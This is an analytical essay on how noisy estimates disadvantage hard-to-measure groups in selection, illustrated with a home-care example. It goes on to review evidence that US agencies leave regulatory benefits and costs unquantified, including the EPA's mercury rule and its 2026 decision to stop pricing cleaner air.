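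In the home-care example, established residents get a larger share of the places as the pool of applicants grows relative to the number of places. Under correct shrinkage, they get 63% of the places when the city selects 10% of applicants, more than 80% when it selects 1%, and about 94% when it selects one person in a thousand. A more selective programme requires a more extreme estimate to win a place, and newcomers' estimates are seldom extreme. Poor measurement should therefore hurt a group most in competitions where the smallest share of applicants wins.

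### Penalties and bonuses for uncertainty

An optimizer can have a reason to go beyond shrinkage in either direction. The cautious rule suits someone who cares more about avoiding a bad outcome than about doing well on average. Ben-Haim proposes a rule of this kind for people who do not trust any probability distribution. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate could be most wrong before the value fell below that minimum. For a single option, this tolerance is

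(estimate − minimum) / s,

where s is the scale of the option's possible error. Suppose one project has an estimated value of 10 and an error scale of 4, while another has an estimate of 8 and an error scale of 1. If the minimum is 5, the tolerances are 1.25 and 3, so the rule picks the more predictable project. If the minimum is 9, the project with an estimate of 8 already falls short and the rule picks the uncertain one. An optimizer of this type therefore avoids hard-to-model options when it has modest requirements but may favour them when only an exceptional result will do.

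An exploration bonus makes sense when a choice also provides information. If the city learns about people's needs mainly by giving them places, correct shrinkage can keep newcomers hard to model, because the city selects few of them and learns little about the rest. The bonus gives up a little expected benefit now for better estimates later. In the home-care example, a bonus of half a standard deviation raises the newcomers' selection rate only from 7.4% to 8.8%. Selecting 10% of each group would require a bonus of about 0.92 standard deviations.

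Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* separates the search for information from the final choice. During the search, it helps to look hardest at the options that seem best, as computer programs do when they add a bonus for uncertainty. This approach is known as "optimism in the face of uncertainty". For the final choice, the commenter would penalize any remaining uncertainty. A hard-to-model party would do well under this arrangement only if the optimizer examined it properly during the search.

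A shortlist is one way to give people that second look. If nurses reassess everyone on a shortlist before the city hands out places, a newcomer with an estimated need of 1 is worth including because their true need might be 2. If it turns out to be 0, the city can help someone else. Emelianov and colleagues study two-stage hiring, in which the employer learns each shortlisted candidate's true quality. Shortlisting equal shares of both groups, rather than taking estimates at face value, improves the final selection if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of jobs or includes a large share of the candidates. For shortlists of intermediate length, equal shares can make the selection worse, but by much less than they improve it at other lengths.

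### When there is no fixed number of places

Many programmes have an eligibility standard instead of a quota. Suppose the city will help everyone whose need is above 1.28, a level that 10% of each group truly reaches. If the city takes its measurements at face value, 12.6% of established residents and 18.2% of newcomers appear to qualify. If it shrinks them correctly, the figures are 7.6% and 3.5%. Both groups then get fewer places than they would if the city knew their true needs, and newcomers lose nearly two-thirds of theirs. No established resident gains from the newcomers' loss, so the only sign of it may be money left over at the end of the year.

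In *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, Lu and Smits (2026) compare the two arrangements. More noise can never raise the average true value of the people selected when the number of places is fixed, but it sometimes can when the standard is fixed, even though the selector loses more value through mistakes. The loss from each mistake is the distance between the person's true value and the standard, so wrongly excluding people who barely qualify loses little but can raise the average of those who remain. If values and errors are normally distributed and independent, noise can raise the average only when a selector without noise would accept more than about 80% of people.

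The average benefit to participants is therefore a poor guide to whether a procedure treats people well. Lu and Smits also show that noise alone can make two groups with the same distribution of need look different. If the city reserved places for 10% of each group, average need would be 1.57 among the established residents it selected and 1.24 among the newcomers. An auditor who saw only these figures might wrongly conclude that newcomers need care less. Acting on that conclusion would shift places away from newcomers because of the city's measurement errors.

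### When people respond to the selector

Home-care applicants can't easily change how much help they need, but students and job applicants can work to improve. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022) include this effort in their model in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*. Effort is a burden, and each candidate chooses how much to make. The selector correctly shrinks the noisy estimates before choosing the best candidates.

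When the prize is small, the noisy group still has the lower selection rate, provided the selector takes a small enough share of candidates. But when the prize is large and effort is equally burdensome for both groups, candidates from the noisy group work harder on average, and the precise group gets less than its share of places.

If effort is harder for one group, perhaps because its families can't afford preparatory courses, that group has the lower selection rate when the prize is large, whichever group the selector measures better. Better measurement alone would then do little for disadvantaged students.

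The result also depends on how people are rewarded. Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz had earlier studied workers whose pay equals their estimated productivity. According to Emelianov and colleagues, the group whose productivity is harder to estimate puts in less effort in that model and earns less on average, because employers discount any improvement its members show. If employers are not allowed to use group information to set pay, both groups put in the same effort.

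All of these results come from theoretical models, most of which assume normal distributions. Emelianov and colleagues also simulated other distributions of merit, including one in which a few candidates have most of it. In their simulations, taking equal shares of each group raised the average quality of the selected candidates by up to 60% compared with face-value selection, and never lowered it by more than 0.1%. The models are less informative about how noisy real evaluations are or whether real selectors shrink their estimates.

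### Does correct shrinkage wrong anyone?

A defender of shrinkage can say that the city should help as much as possible with the information it has. No other way of using the same signals meets more need on average. The rule also treats applicants alike in one important sense, because two people with the same estimated need have the same chance of a place, whichever group they belong to. Giving more places to newcomers would mean turning away established residents who, as far as anyone can tell, need care more.

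The critic instead compares people with the same true need. Suppose two people each have a need of 2, which puts both in the top 3% of applicants. Under correct shrinkage, the established resident has a 93% chance of a place and the newcomer has a 48% chance, only because nurses saw the resident more often. The face-value rule favours newcomers as a group, but it only narrows this gap, to 78% for the established resident and 65% for the newcomer. The extra places it gives newcomers go mostly to those with less need whose scores were too high by chance.

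As long as need estimates are noisier for some people than for others, the city cannot satisfy both sides with a single cutoff. The cutoff gives people with equal estimates the same chance, but people with equal true need different chances. A special allowance for newcomers could narrow the gap for people in great need, but only by treating people with equal estimates differently.

To test for neglect, we compare what the optimizer does with what it would do if it knew the party's outcomes. If the city knew every newcomer's true need but still had only signals for established residents, and shrank its estimates correctly, it would give places to about 11.3% of newcomers instead of 7.4%. Newcomers therefore get about four too few places per hundred newcomers, and this shortfall would recur in every round of applications. By the definition, the city systematically neglects them, even though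 it uses its data as well as possible.

When the city takes its measurements at face value, the opposite happens. It selects 12.6% of newcomers, but would select only 8.7% if it fully knew their needs. Newcomers still get slightly less help than they would with full knowledge, if the benefit of a place equals the need it meets. Full knowledge would raise the need met per newcomer from 0.146 to 0.159, because the smaller number of places would go to the right people. Under correct shrinkage, full knowledge would raise it from 0.099 to 0.191, a shortfall about seven times as large.

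The definition doesn't settle who is to blame. It identifies a loss that better information would remove, and the defender can fairly reply that the city didn't have that information. But the city decided how many assessments each person would get. With three more for each newcomer, the two groups would be equally easy to measure, both would be selected at a rate of 10%, and the average need of the people selected would rise from 1.42 to 1.57. Shrinking the signals correctly, instead of taking them at face value, raises that average by only 0.06. A city that wanted to meet as much need as possible would therefore have a strong reason to collect the data, unless the assessments cost more than the extra help was worth.

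Emelianov and colleagues are less hopeful, calling differences in noise between groups "mostly inevitable and hardly fixable". That may be true of an employer judging people from an unfamiliar background, or of a lender whose applicants have little credit history, but it is less convincing when the evaluator can repeat the test. The city's nurses could concentrate on reassessing people with higher scores, since a newcomer who scored −2 has only about a 1 in 500 chance of having enough need to pass the cutoff.

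If the city cannot get more data, it could reserve an equal share of places for each group. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, when the groups have the same normal distribution of merit, this improves on face-value selection unless the selector takes exactly half of the candidates. In the home-care example, it raises the average need of the people selected from 1.36 to 1.41, which is only about 1% lower than with correct shrinkage. The general limit that Emelianov and colleagues derive for this loss is about 12% here.

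The defender is right that this 1% is a real loss and that it will fall on people in need. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how much the city values giving people with the same need a similar chance. Even with equal shares, an established resident whose need is 2 would have an 87% chance of a place, while a newcomer with the same need would have a 57% chance.

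## How often do governments leave benefits and costs uncounted?

Unlike the city in the home-care example, which had at least a noisy estimate of every applicant's need, government agencies often have no figure for some of the people a rule would help or harm. Masur and Posner collected all 106 major rules that 14 US agencies issued from 2010 through 2013 and found complete figures for both costs and benefits in only two.

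| | At least some costs have a figure | No costs have a figure |
|---|---|---|
| At least some benefits have a figure | 50 | 9 |
| No benefits have a figure | 36 | 11 |

Agencies gave no figure for benefits in 47 rules (44%) and no figure for costs in 20 (19%). They gave figures for both in 50 rules, but said those figures were incomplete in 48 of them.

Masur and Posner use "quantify" and "monetize" almost interchangeably, so their count mixes benefits of unknown size with benefits that had been measured but not given a dollar value. In 2011, for example, the Department of Energy estimated that its standard for clothes dryers and room air conditioners would cut mercury emissions by 0.073 tons but put no dollar value on the reduction.

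In 77 of the 104 rules with gaps (74%), agencies blamed a lack of data, trouble with modelling or a similar problem. In only nine did they argue that an effect was impossible to quantify in principle, usually because it involved dignity or fairness.

Masur and Posner think agencies could have filled many of these gaps in the data. When the Department of Health and Human Services set a standard for gluten-free labels in 2013, it did not know how much of the food eaten by people with celiac disease carried such a label. It had run surveys on similar questions and could have run one on this. In the same year, the Department of Homeland Security allowed some visa applicants to stay with their American relatives while they waited for a decision. It gave no figure for the benefit to those families because it could not say how long people had waited abroad under the old system. Masur and Posner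 find it implausible that the department had no record of its own processing times.

One missing number can also lead an agency to leave out others it could supply. After the BP oil spill of 2010, the Department of the Interior tightened the safety rules for deepwater drilling. It put the chance of a catastrophic spill at 1 in 4,123 for each new well, but it could not estimate how far the new measures would reduce that chance. It also gave no figure for the damage a spill would do. By February 2013, BP's spill had cost the company $42.2 billion.

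Practice also varies between agencies. The Department of Energy gave at least partial figures for both costs and benefits in all ten of its rules, while the Department of Agriculture gave no figure for benefits in any of its four. One of those four rules required shops to label meat and other foods with their country of origin, and researchers had already studied how much American shoppers would pay for such labels. Masur and Posner attribute the differences partly to the laws each agency carries out and partly to how much experience and data it has.

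### Newer counts

In *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026) looked at 200 US analyses from 2016 through 2020 and found that agencies had monetized at least some benefits and some costs in only 54. That is a smaller share than Masur and Posner found, but the two samples include different kinds of rules, so the figures do not show that agencies got worse.

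The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, publishes a count in its *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025). The report covers fiscal year 2023 and is the newest edition available, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why we need a regulatory budget*. Agencies monetized both costs and benefits for 19 rules, only costs for ten and only benefits for one. They therefore left one side unmonetized for 11 of these 30 rules (36.7%), and for ten of the 11 that side was the benefits.

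The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* gives the same percentage but describes it as the share of rules in which agencies did not "quantify" one side. OMB's word is "monetized", so agencies may have expressed some of the missing benefits in other units, such as illnesses avoided. The percentage also excludes rules with no dollar estimate on either side, and it does not show how complete the estimates were for the other 19.

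OMB's totals for those 19 rules are $30.7 billion to $49.0 billion a year in benefits and $9.6 billion to $11.9 billion a year in costs, in 2001 dollars. These totals exclude the ten rules with only a cost figure. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Goodbye to the roaring twenties of regulation?* puts the cost of those ten at $1.92 billion a year, compared with $16.1 billion for the 19. The average cost was about $190 million a year for a rule without a benefit figure and about $850 million for a rule with both figures.

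Masur and Posner found a similar gap in their older data, where rules without a benefit figure cost roughly $150 million on average and rules with one cost roughly $750 million. Agencies may put more work into analysing expensive rules. Or they may seldom issue an expensive rule without a benefit figure to justify it, which would be worse for people whose benefits are hard to count. The averages fit both explanations. The two most expensive rules without a benefit figure in their data implemented the Affordable Care Act, which required the department to issue them.

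The most lopsided figures come from education. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Assessments in Education Policy*, by Viviana Rodriguez Andrade, Clive Belfield and Brooks Bowden, examines 28 federal analyses of education rules from 2006 to 2015. The Regulatory Review reports that 93% of them mentioned costs and 82% mentioned benefits, but 71% gave a dollar value for costs and only 4% (one analysis) gave one for benefits.

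Weak data is only part of the explanation. *Essays on Economics of Education* (Rodriguez Andrade, 2021) reports that most of the analyses dealt with the administrative burden of complying with the law, and few attempted to weigh the benefits and costs to society. Better data on what pupils learn would not change the result of an administrative burden analysis, because the analysts were not calculating effects on pupils.

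### What the Environmental Protection Agency leaves out

None of these counts distinguishes trivial gaps from serious ones. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, tried to do so by recording how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the benefits it left uncounted in 45 analyses of major rules from October 2002 to September 2015. Sinden chose the EPA because researchers often regard it as the best US agency at this kind of analysis.

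In 36 of the 45 analyses (80%), the EPA left out benefits that it called important, significant or substantial, or used similar terms for. It used these terms without qualification in 27 of the 36 and hedged in nine, with words such as "potentially". The other nine of the 45 analyses also left out whole categories of benefits, but the EPA did not comment on their size. In three of the 45, it monetized no benefits.

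In 15 analyses, the monetized benefits were, or might have been, smaller than the monetized costs, usually by a wide margin. In eight of those 15, the EPA had called the uncounted benefits important, significant or substantial. These adjectives are weak evidence of how large the benefits were, because an agency defending a rule has a reason to describe them generously. But they do show that some of the totals are not enough to judge whether a rule was worthwhile.

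Sinden found no case in which the EPA gave incommensurability as its reason for leaving a benefit out. The most common specific reason was a lack of time, money or other resources, which appeared in more than two-thirds of the analyses. The EPA's gaps therefore depend partly on the resources it has to fill them, much as newcomers in the home-care example were hard to measure because the city assessed them only once.

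Reducing fine particles accounts for most of the benefits that the EPA monetizes in its air rules. The sample included 33 analyses of rules under the Clean Air Act. In 15 of them, the EPA monetized only the health benefits of reducing fine particles, although it expected each rule to reduce other harmful pollutants. In four more, reducing fine particles accounted for at least 99% of the monetized benefits.

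Fifteen of these rules dealt with toxic pollutants that the Clean Air Act calls hazardous air pollutants, which include benzene, formaldehyde and arsenic. In 13 of the 15 analyses, the EPA put no value on reducing them. In the other two, which concerned mercury from power plants, it valued only a small part of the harm. Most of the 13 analyses still had a benefit total, because equipment that captures toxic pollutants often captures fine particles too.

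People who breathe benzene are therefore in much the same position as the village in the river example, which benefited only because a town that the regulator counted wanted the same river cleaned. Until January 2026, a rule that protected them from benzene had large monetized benefits if it also removed many fine particles, but an equally protective rule that removed no particles would have had none. The EPA then stopped putting money values on fine particles, so even the first rule would now have no monetized health benefit if particles were all the agency had counted.

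The EPA quantified some ecological effects in seven of the 45 analyses, six of which concerned water rules. In 35 it described ecological effects only in words, sometimes over several pages, and in three it did not mention them.

Whether a government counts a benefit can depend on whether the benefit has a market price. In its 2002 analysis of a rule on water pollution from large livestock farms, the EPA put a dollar value on preventing cattle deaths from contaminated drinking water, but not on preventing illness among people who use coastal waters for recreation.

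### Which people drop out

When the EPA estimated the benefits of a 2010 rule on renovating homes with lead paint, it counted some people and missed others who face the same harm. It put a dollar value on two benefits: the earnings that children under six would otherwise lose because lead had lowered their IQ, and the avoided cost of treating cardiovascular disease in adults. Sinden points out that the EPA did not include people in detached houses next door, or children who spend time at a friend's or relative's house that is being renovated. The EPA said it had chosen groups "for which calculations can be readily made".

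Lead dust harms visiting children in the same way as children who live in the house, and nothing suggests that the EPA cared less about visitors. Housing surveys record who lives in a home, but finding out who visits is much harder. Leaving visiting children uncounted made the rule look less valuable than it was, although they still benefited once the EPA issued it.

In other cases, an agency counts the right people but only some of what might happen to them. Sinden cites Sunstein's earlier study of the EPA's analysis of arsenic in drinking water. The EPA gave no figure for five of the seven cancers associated with arsenic, or for effects on the lungs, heart, immune system, nerves and hormones. Nobody drinking the water knows which disease they might get, so these gaps lower the estimated value of protecting all of them.

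Masur and Posner also noticed that some agencies calculated how many lives a rule would save but gave no figure for the non-fatal illnesses it would prevent. In earlier work, they had found agencies that claimed they could not quantify cases of bronchitis, emphysema and asthma, although researchers have published estimates of what non-fatal illnesses cost. This practice makes a rule that mainly prevents long illnesses look worse than one that mainly prevents deaths.

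Agencies can also leave out people who each have only a small stake. When the EPA set limits on nutrient pollution in Florida's lakes and rivers, it estimated how much Florida households would pay for cleaner water. Residents of other states might have paid something too, and the agency acknowledged that even small sums could add up to a substantial total. But it lacked the information to estimate them, so it counted only Floridians.

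When one benefit of a rule is hard to price, agencies sometimes leave easier ones unpriced too. In 2011, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission extended protection to more workers with disabilities, partly for the sake of their dignity. It also expected the workers to become more productive and employers to keep staff who would otherwise have left. One commenter cited research that put the value of accommodating a worker's disability at $1,000 to $5,500. The commission did not use those figures or produce its own. Masur and Posner argue that it should have estimated the economic benefits first and then stated separately how much weight it gave to dignity.

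### Groups within the total, in Europe and the United States

Even a complete total of benefits and costs would not show how a particular group fares. Cecot and colleagues searched 907 analyses from 2016 through 2020 in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union for any discussion of how a policy would affect a demographic group, such as people on low incomes. In each place, 6% to 9% of the analyses included such a discussion. Only three analyses, two American and one from the EU, gave a figure for a group's net benefits (its benefits minus its costs).

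The three governments analyse different kinds of policies, so these percentages do not show which does best. Official encouragement seems to have made little difference. Since 2003, British Treasury guidance has encouraged analysts to give more weight to gains for poorer people and to explain why if they don't. Only five of the 489 British analyses used such weights, mainly for policies that moved income between rich and poor. Cecot and colleagues also examined eight US analyses from the first two years of the Biden administration, which had made equity a priority. Agencies were more likely to discuss environmental justice but still did not calculate any group's net benefits.

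The evidence on how often European officials quantify any benefits is older. Sinden cites Andrea Renda's 2006 study of the European Commission's first 70 impact assessments. The Commission monetized some benefits in 28% of them and quantified all or nearly all benefits in 14%.

In 2009, the Commission adopted guidelines that called for a full cost-benefit analysis only if officials could quantify and monetize the most significant part of both costs and benefits. This rule keeps officials from comparing a nearly complete total of costs with only part of the benefits. US agencies have no such exemption. In its 2010 guidelines, the EPA told its analysts to calculate net benefits even if they could not monetize important benefits or costs.

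### Why costs are easier to count

If a rule requires a factory to fit a scrubber to its chimney, an agency can look up the price of a scrubber. To put a dollar value on the cleaner air, it must establish that the pollutant is harmful, how much harm a given dose does, how many people are breathing how much of it, and what avoiding that harm is worth. If the agency had an independent 80% chance of finding good enough evidence for each step, it would complete all four only 41% of the time. In Sinden's sample, the EPA reported gaps at each of these steps in roughly a third to a half of the analyses.

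Firms that must comply with a rule know what it will cost them and have a reason to tell the agency. Masur and Posner point out that if a firm submits an estimate and the agency ignores it, a court is likely to strike down the rule. Families whose children might visit a renovated house have no financial records to submit. How easily an agency can model people therefore depends partly on whether they keep records and have the means to take part in the rulemaking.

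Courts can require an agency to estimate costs even when it has a plausible reason for not doing so. The Regulatory Review describes a case in which the Securities and Exchange Commission said it could not reliably estimate the cost of new rules for mutual funds because it did not know how the funds would choose to comply. A federal appeals court held that uncertainty did not excuse the commission from making the best estimate it could. Courts have only occasionally required agencies to estimate benefits, as in the 2008 decision on greenhouse gas emissions.

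A cost estimate can be easy to produce and still be wrong. Regulators sometimes overestimate a rule's costs because they do not foresee that new technology will make compliance cheaper. They may also understate the rule's benefits in the same analysis.

### When costs are the hard part

Agencies leave costs uncounted too. Besides the 20 rules with no cost figure, Masur and Posner found 28 in which the agency had counted some costs and left out others. They judge most of the missing costs to be small. These were usually the administrative expenses of running or following a new scheme, and they often fell on the agency itself. Some costs fell on ordinary people. In 2010, the Treasury required everyone who received federal benefits to accept payment by direct deposit. It acknowledged "intangible emotional costs" for people who feared or resisted the change but gave no figure for them.

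The harm to workers who lose their jobs may be a larger omission. Agencies do not normally count unemployment as a cost of regulation, though Masur and Posner have argued that they should. Losing a job can damage a person's dignity as well as their income. Agencies that cite dignity as a reason to regulate should also consider the dignity of workers who would lose their jobs as a result.

In financial regulation, OMB reports that independent agencies, whose rules it does not review, have largely monetized the costs of disclosing information because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires it. They generally do not monetize the costs of changing how markets are regulated.

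When an agency repeals or weakens a rule, the money that firms save becomes the benefit, and the harm to health or the environment becomes the cost. If preventing asthma attacks was an unquantified benefit of the rule, the additional attacks caused by its repeal are an unquantified cost. Sinden left four deregulatory rules out of the sample because of this reversal.

The reversal gives an agency that wants to repeal a rule a reason to quantify fewer of the rule's benefits. In 2017, the EPA proposed repealing a rule that protected wetlands and published a new analysis of it. Sinden reports that the agency cut its estimate of the rule's benefits by 85% to 90% by classifying benefits as unquantifiable even though it had previously quantified them. The rule's monetized benefits no longer exceeded its costs, which strengthened the case for repeal.

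Repeals can also distort the counts. Agencies typically record the savings from a repeal as a negative cost instead of a benefit. Four of the 36 rules that Masur and Posner list as having cost figures but no benefit figures had negative costs, so at least part of those rules' benefit may have been recorded as a negative cost. Asking whose gains and losses have no figure is more informative than asking whether the gap is labelled a cost or a benefit, because people exposed to pollution are hard to count whether the government tightens or loosens a rule.

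### From omissions to harm

None of these studies measures how much anyone lost because an agency left them out. Measuring that would require valuing the missing benefits, and scholars disagree about how to do so. In a study of 136 regulations, Robert Hahn assigned zero benefits to dozens of rules whose benefits the agencies had not valued in money, including rules that required double hulls on oil tankers and protected farm workers from toxic pesticides. Richard Parker objected that such rules must have done some good.

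Hahn replied that any number other than zero would be arbitrary, and that counting blanks as zero gives agencies a reason to supply figures. Masur and Posner answer that this incentive is useless if the data are impossible or too expensive to get. They also think an experienced official's guess is better than zero. Parker, Masur and Posner have the stronger case here, because zero is also a guess, and it is almost certainly too low for a rule that keeps pesticides away from farm workers.

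A large omission may leave a decision unchanged. In 44 of the 48 rules with partial figures for both benefits and costs, the counted benefits already exceeded the counted costs, so adding more benefits would only have strengthened the case for issuing the rule. The people left out might still have gained from a stricter version. In 18 of Sinden's 45 analyses, the EPA estimated costs and benefits only for the rule it finally issued, so those analyses do little to show whether a stricter one would have been better.

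The samples also consist almost entirely of rules that agencies issued. If an agency abandons a proposal because it has not counted most of the benefits, these studies leave out the people the rule would have helped. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Masur and Posner that people used to think the commission biased its analyses against new rules by refusing to quantify any benefits except effects on human health. Masur and Posner could not verify this because their data do not include rules that agencies never issued.

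## Do uncounted interests lose when the decision is made?

People whose benefits have no figure often get the rule that helps them anyway. Agencies issued 47 of the 106 major rules in Masur and Posner's sample without any figure for benefits. They seem more reluctant to issue a rule when the figures look bad, so a low benefit figure may hurt a rule's chances more than having no figure. Among the 48 rules with partial figures for both costs and benefits, the known costs exceeded the known benefits in only four, and in three of those the agency was legally required to act.

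### When words are enough

In 2013 the Department of Labor issued a rule barring federal contractors from job discrimination against certain groups of veterans. It said the rule would help veterans find contractors who were hiring, and concluded that the benefits justified the costs. Masur and Posner object that the benefits are ordinary labour-market gains, which the department could have estimated. The department also appealed to equity, which it called difficult or impossible to quantify. But its own data showed that veterans had lower unemployment and higher median incomes than other people, so a rule that helped veterans in general might have made incomes less equal.

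Describing effects in words instead of numbers also helped the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission justify its 2011 rule on workers with disabilities. The commission estimated that the rule would cost employers $60 million to $183 million a year. Its main benefit figure was the average of $1,978 that an employer saves by not having to replace a worker, compared with $150 for a typical accommodation. But if employers could save $1,978 by spending $150, most would presumably do so without a rule. The commission also expected the rule to increase employment, although Masur and Posner cite evidence that the law behind it had reduced the employment of disabled people. They think the rule's total benefits would exceed its costs if each affected worker valued the accommodation at about $1,000. Still, because the commission described effects in words, it could leave out a possible harm to the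 people it meant to help.

A decision can also favor an uncounted interest but do less for it than it should. When the EPA proposed limits on carbon dioxide from power plants in 2014, it estimated net benefits of $49 billion to $84 billion by 2030, leaving out, among other things, the health benefits of reducing ozone and mercury. The benefits it did count were more than enough to justify the rule, but Masur and Posner argue that a full count might have justified a stricter one.

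### The mercury rule

The EPA's 2012 rule on toxic emissions from coal- and oil-fired power plants is the best-known counterexample. The agency estimated the rule's annual cost at $9.6 billion and the annual benefits of reducing mercury at about $5 million.

To reach the $5 million, the EPA identified the waterways the rule would affect, counted the people living near them, and used surveys to estimate how many caught and ate freshwater fish. It then used birth rates to calculate how many children were exposed in the womb, about 239,000 a year. It estimated from the mercury in their mothers' diets that these children would lose 25,545 IQ points in total, or about a tenth of a point each. The rule would cut mercury deposits by about 2% and so save about 510 points, which the agency valued at roughly $10,000 each.

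The EPA's method left out most of the mercury that pregnant women consume because, as Sinden points out, it excluded all fish caught commercially and all fish from foreign waters. The EPA also gave no figure for damage to memory, the heart or the immune system, for harm to wildlife, or for any toxic pollutant other than mercury. It said that it lacked time and resources, and that some of the evidence only suggested a causal link. Masur and Posner reply that it could have given its best estimates and explained how uncertain they were. To reach its figure for children, the EPA must have worked out how many adults were exposed, but it never reported that number.

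To show how much one omission could matter, they suppose that mercury gives each of 16.7 million exposed adults a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fatal heart attack. That would mean about 335 deaths, and a 2% cut in mercury would prevent between six and seven of them. The EPA values each life saved at $7.4 million, so the benefit would be about $50 million. The risk is invented, but the example shows that counting one more disease could make the estimated mercury benefits ten times larger. Even then, they would be only about half of 1% of the rule's cost.

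The rule's total benefits were far larger, because the equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles. The EPA estimated the total at $37 billion to $90 billion a year, almost all of it from removing the particles. The priced mercury benefits alone would not have come close to justifying the protection of people who ate contaminated fish, but the total easily did once the EPA included the benefits to people who breathed the same plants' smoke.

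The case reached the Supreme Court as *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to regulate these plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary", and the agency had made that finding without considering cost. The Court held that the agency had to consider cost when making the finding. Justice Scalia wrote that nobody would call it rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits".

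The EPA's legal error was to treat cost as irrelevant, and a larger benefit figure would not have fixed it. The Court also said the agency did not have to give every advantage and disadvantage a money value. Masur and Posner therefore go too far when they call the decision to leave the other mercury benefits unpriced "fatal to the regulation". The Court left open whether the particle benefits could count toward the finding, although Masur and Posner read the opinion as ruling them out. The lopsided ratio clearly impressed the majority, but nobody can say that a better ratio would have changed the votes.

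The emission limits also outlasted the ruling. A lower court left them in force while the EPA reconsidered. In 2016 the agency repeated its finding, this time taking cost into account. Under President Trump it reversed the finding in 2020 but kept the limits. According to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, the agency excluded the particle benefits from its case for reversal because they were a side effect of the rule. The Biden administration restored the finding in 2023 and tightened some of the limits in 2024. In June 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the 2024 changes.

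The estimated benefits of the same equipment therefore fell from tens of billions of dollars to a few million, then rose again, as administrations changed which benefits they counted. The 2012 limits continued to protect the people who ate the fish through both the ruling and the 2020 reversal. If the missing figures harmed them, it was probably by preventing a stricter rule, which Masur and Posner think the EPA might have written had it understood the full benefits.

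### Is an unknown benefit worth zero?

Hahn argued for scoring unpriced benefits as zero partly because of incentives and partly because any other number would be arbitrary. Hahn also argued that officials should consider the unpriced effects alongside the total anyway. Masur and Posner answer that this third reason "gives away the game". If officials may properly let unpriced effects override the total, a negative total does not show that they were wrong to issue the rule.

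Parker's dispute with Hahn included a 1995 rule on waste incinerators. The EPA could put a dollar value on the reductions in particles, acid gases and nitrogen oxides, but not on those in dioxin, cadmium, mercury and lead. Hahn disregarded the reductions without a dollar value, although those four pollutants were known to be dangerous.

Parker objected to this but also blamed the EPA, which had spent pages on how poisonous these substances are in general. The agency never explained whether current emissions posed a significant risk, or how much of that risk came from incinerators. Parker thought it might be unfair to demand numbers but wanted an explanation. Masur and Posner doubt that an agency can explain a risk without numbers, because if it calls the risk "significant" it will soon have to say how large it is.

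They propose that officials write down a guess. Suppose a factory starts using a chemical that causes cancer in rats at very high doses. Some people exposed to it have developed cancer, though nobody knows whether the chemical was responsible, and factory workers complain of headaches. Protective masks would cost $1 million. An economist who values the masks at zero because no study has measured the risk ignores this evidence and the experience of a safety official who has seen many similar chemicals turn out to be dangerous.

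Under shrinkage, the best estimate for an unmeasured chemical is the average for similar chemicals, which is unlikely to be zero in this case.

An official who wants a rule could guess high. Masur and Posner would require agencies to publish their guesses, label them as guesses and revise them as evidence arrives. If the disability commission had guessed $1,000 per worker, employers could later have produced surveys showing that workers valued the help at only $50 or $100. The White House could also trust an agency less if it often had to revise its guesses. These checks depend on someone later collecting the evidence, which is least likely when the affected people are few, poor or hard to find.

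### What courts have allowed

Courts have given unquantified benefits a limited role. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of a ban on asbestos products. The EPA had counted lives saved only until 2000 and treated those saved later as an unquantified benefit. The court said that unquantified benefits could tip the balance in a close case but could not make up for a large gap between the priced costs and benefits. It also objected, among other things, that the EPA had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives to a ban. The people who would have died of asbestos disease after 2000 were hard to model mainly because the agency had chosen to stop counting then.

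In *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005), the mutual-fund case, the court treated uncertain costs differently, holding that uncertainty did not excuse an agency from estimating them. Together, the two rulings would require agencies to estimate uncertain costs but let uncertain benefits decide only near-ties. People who stood to gain from a rule would then lose whenever the priced figures were far apart. But the rulings came from different courts and concerned different statutes, and in the 2008 decision on greenhouse gases, the court faulted an agency for leaving out a benefit.

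Some statutes forbid agencies to base a decision on total costs and benefits. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards to protect health. In 2025 the agency asked an appeals court to throw out the stricter soot standard it had set the year before, arguing in part that it had failed to consider the cost to businesses. The judges unanimously refused, leaving the standard in place for now (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). Under such laws, people whose benefits are hard to price are less likely to be harmed when the analysis leaves those benefits out.

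### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In January 2026, the EPA decided to stop putting money values on reductions in fine particles and ozone. The decision was unusual because the agency had been producing those figures for decades. It announced the change in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides that help form both pollutants.

Fourteen months earlier, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) had valued the reduction in nitrogen oxides under the proposed rule at $27 million or $92 million a year. The two estimates come from different health studies, and the agency warned readers not to treat them as the ends of a range. The estimates differed far more for ozone ($5.8 million or $49 million) than for particles ($21 million or $43 million).

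The proposed rule also had side effects. The equipment that removes nitrogen oxides releases some ammonia, which forms fine particles, and makes turbines slightly less efficient, which increases carbon dioxide emissions. After subtracting these effects and the compliance costs, the EPA estimated either a net loss of $59 million or a net benefit of $340 million from 2025 to 2032, so even with a full set of figures it was unclear whether the rule was worthwhile.

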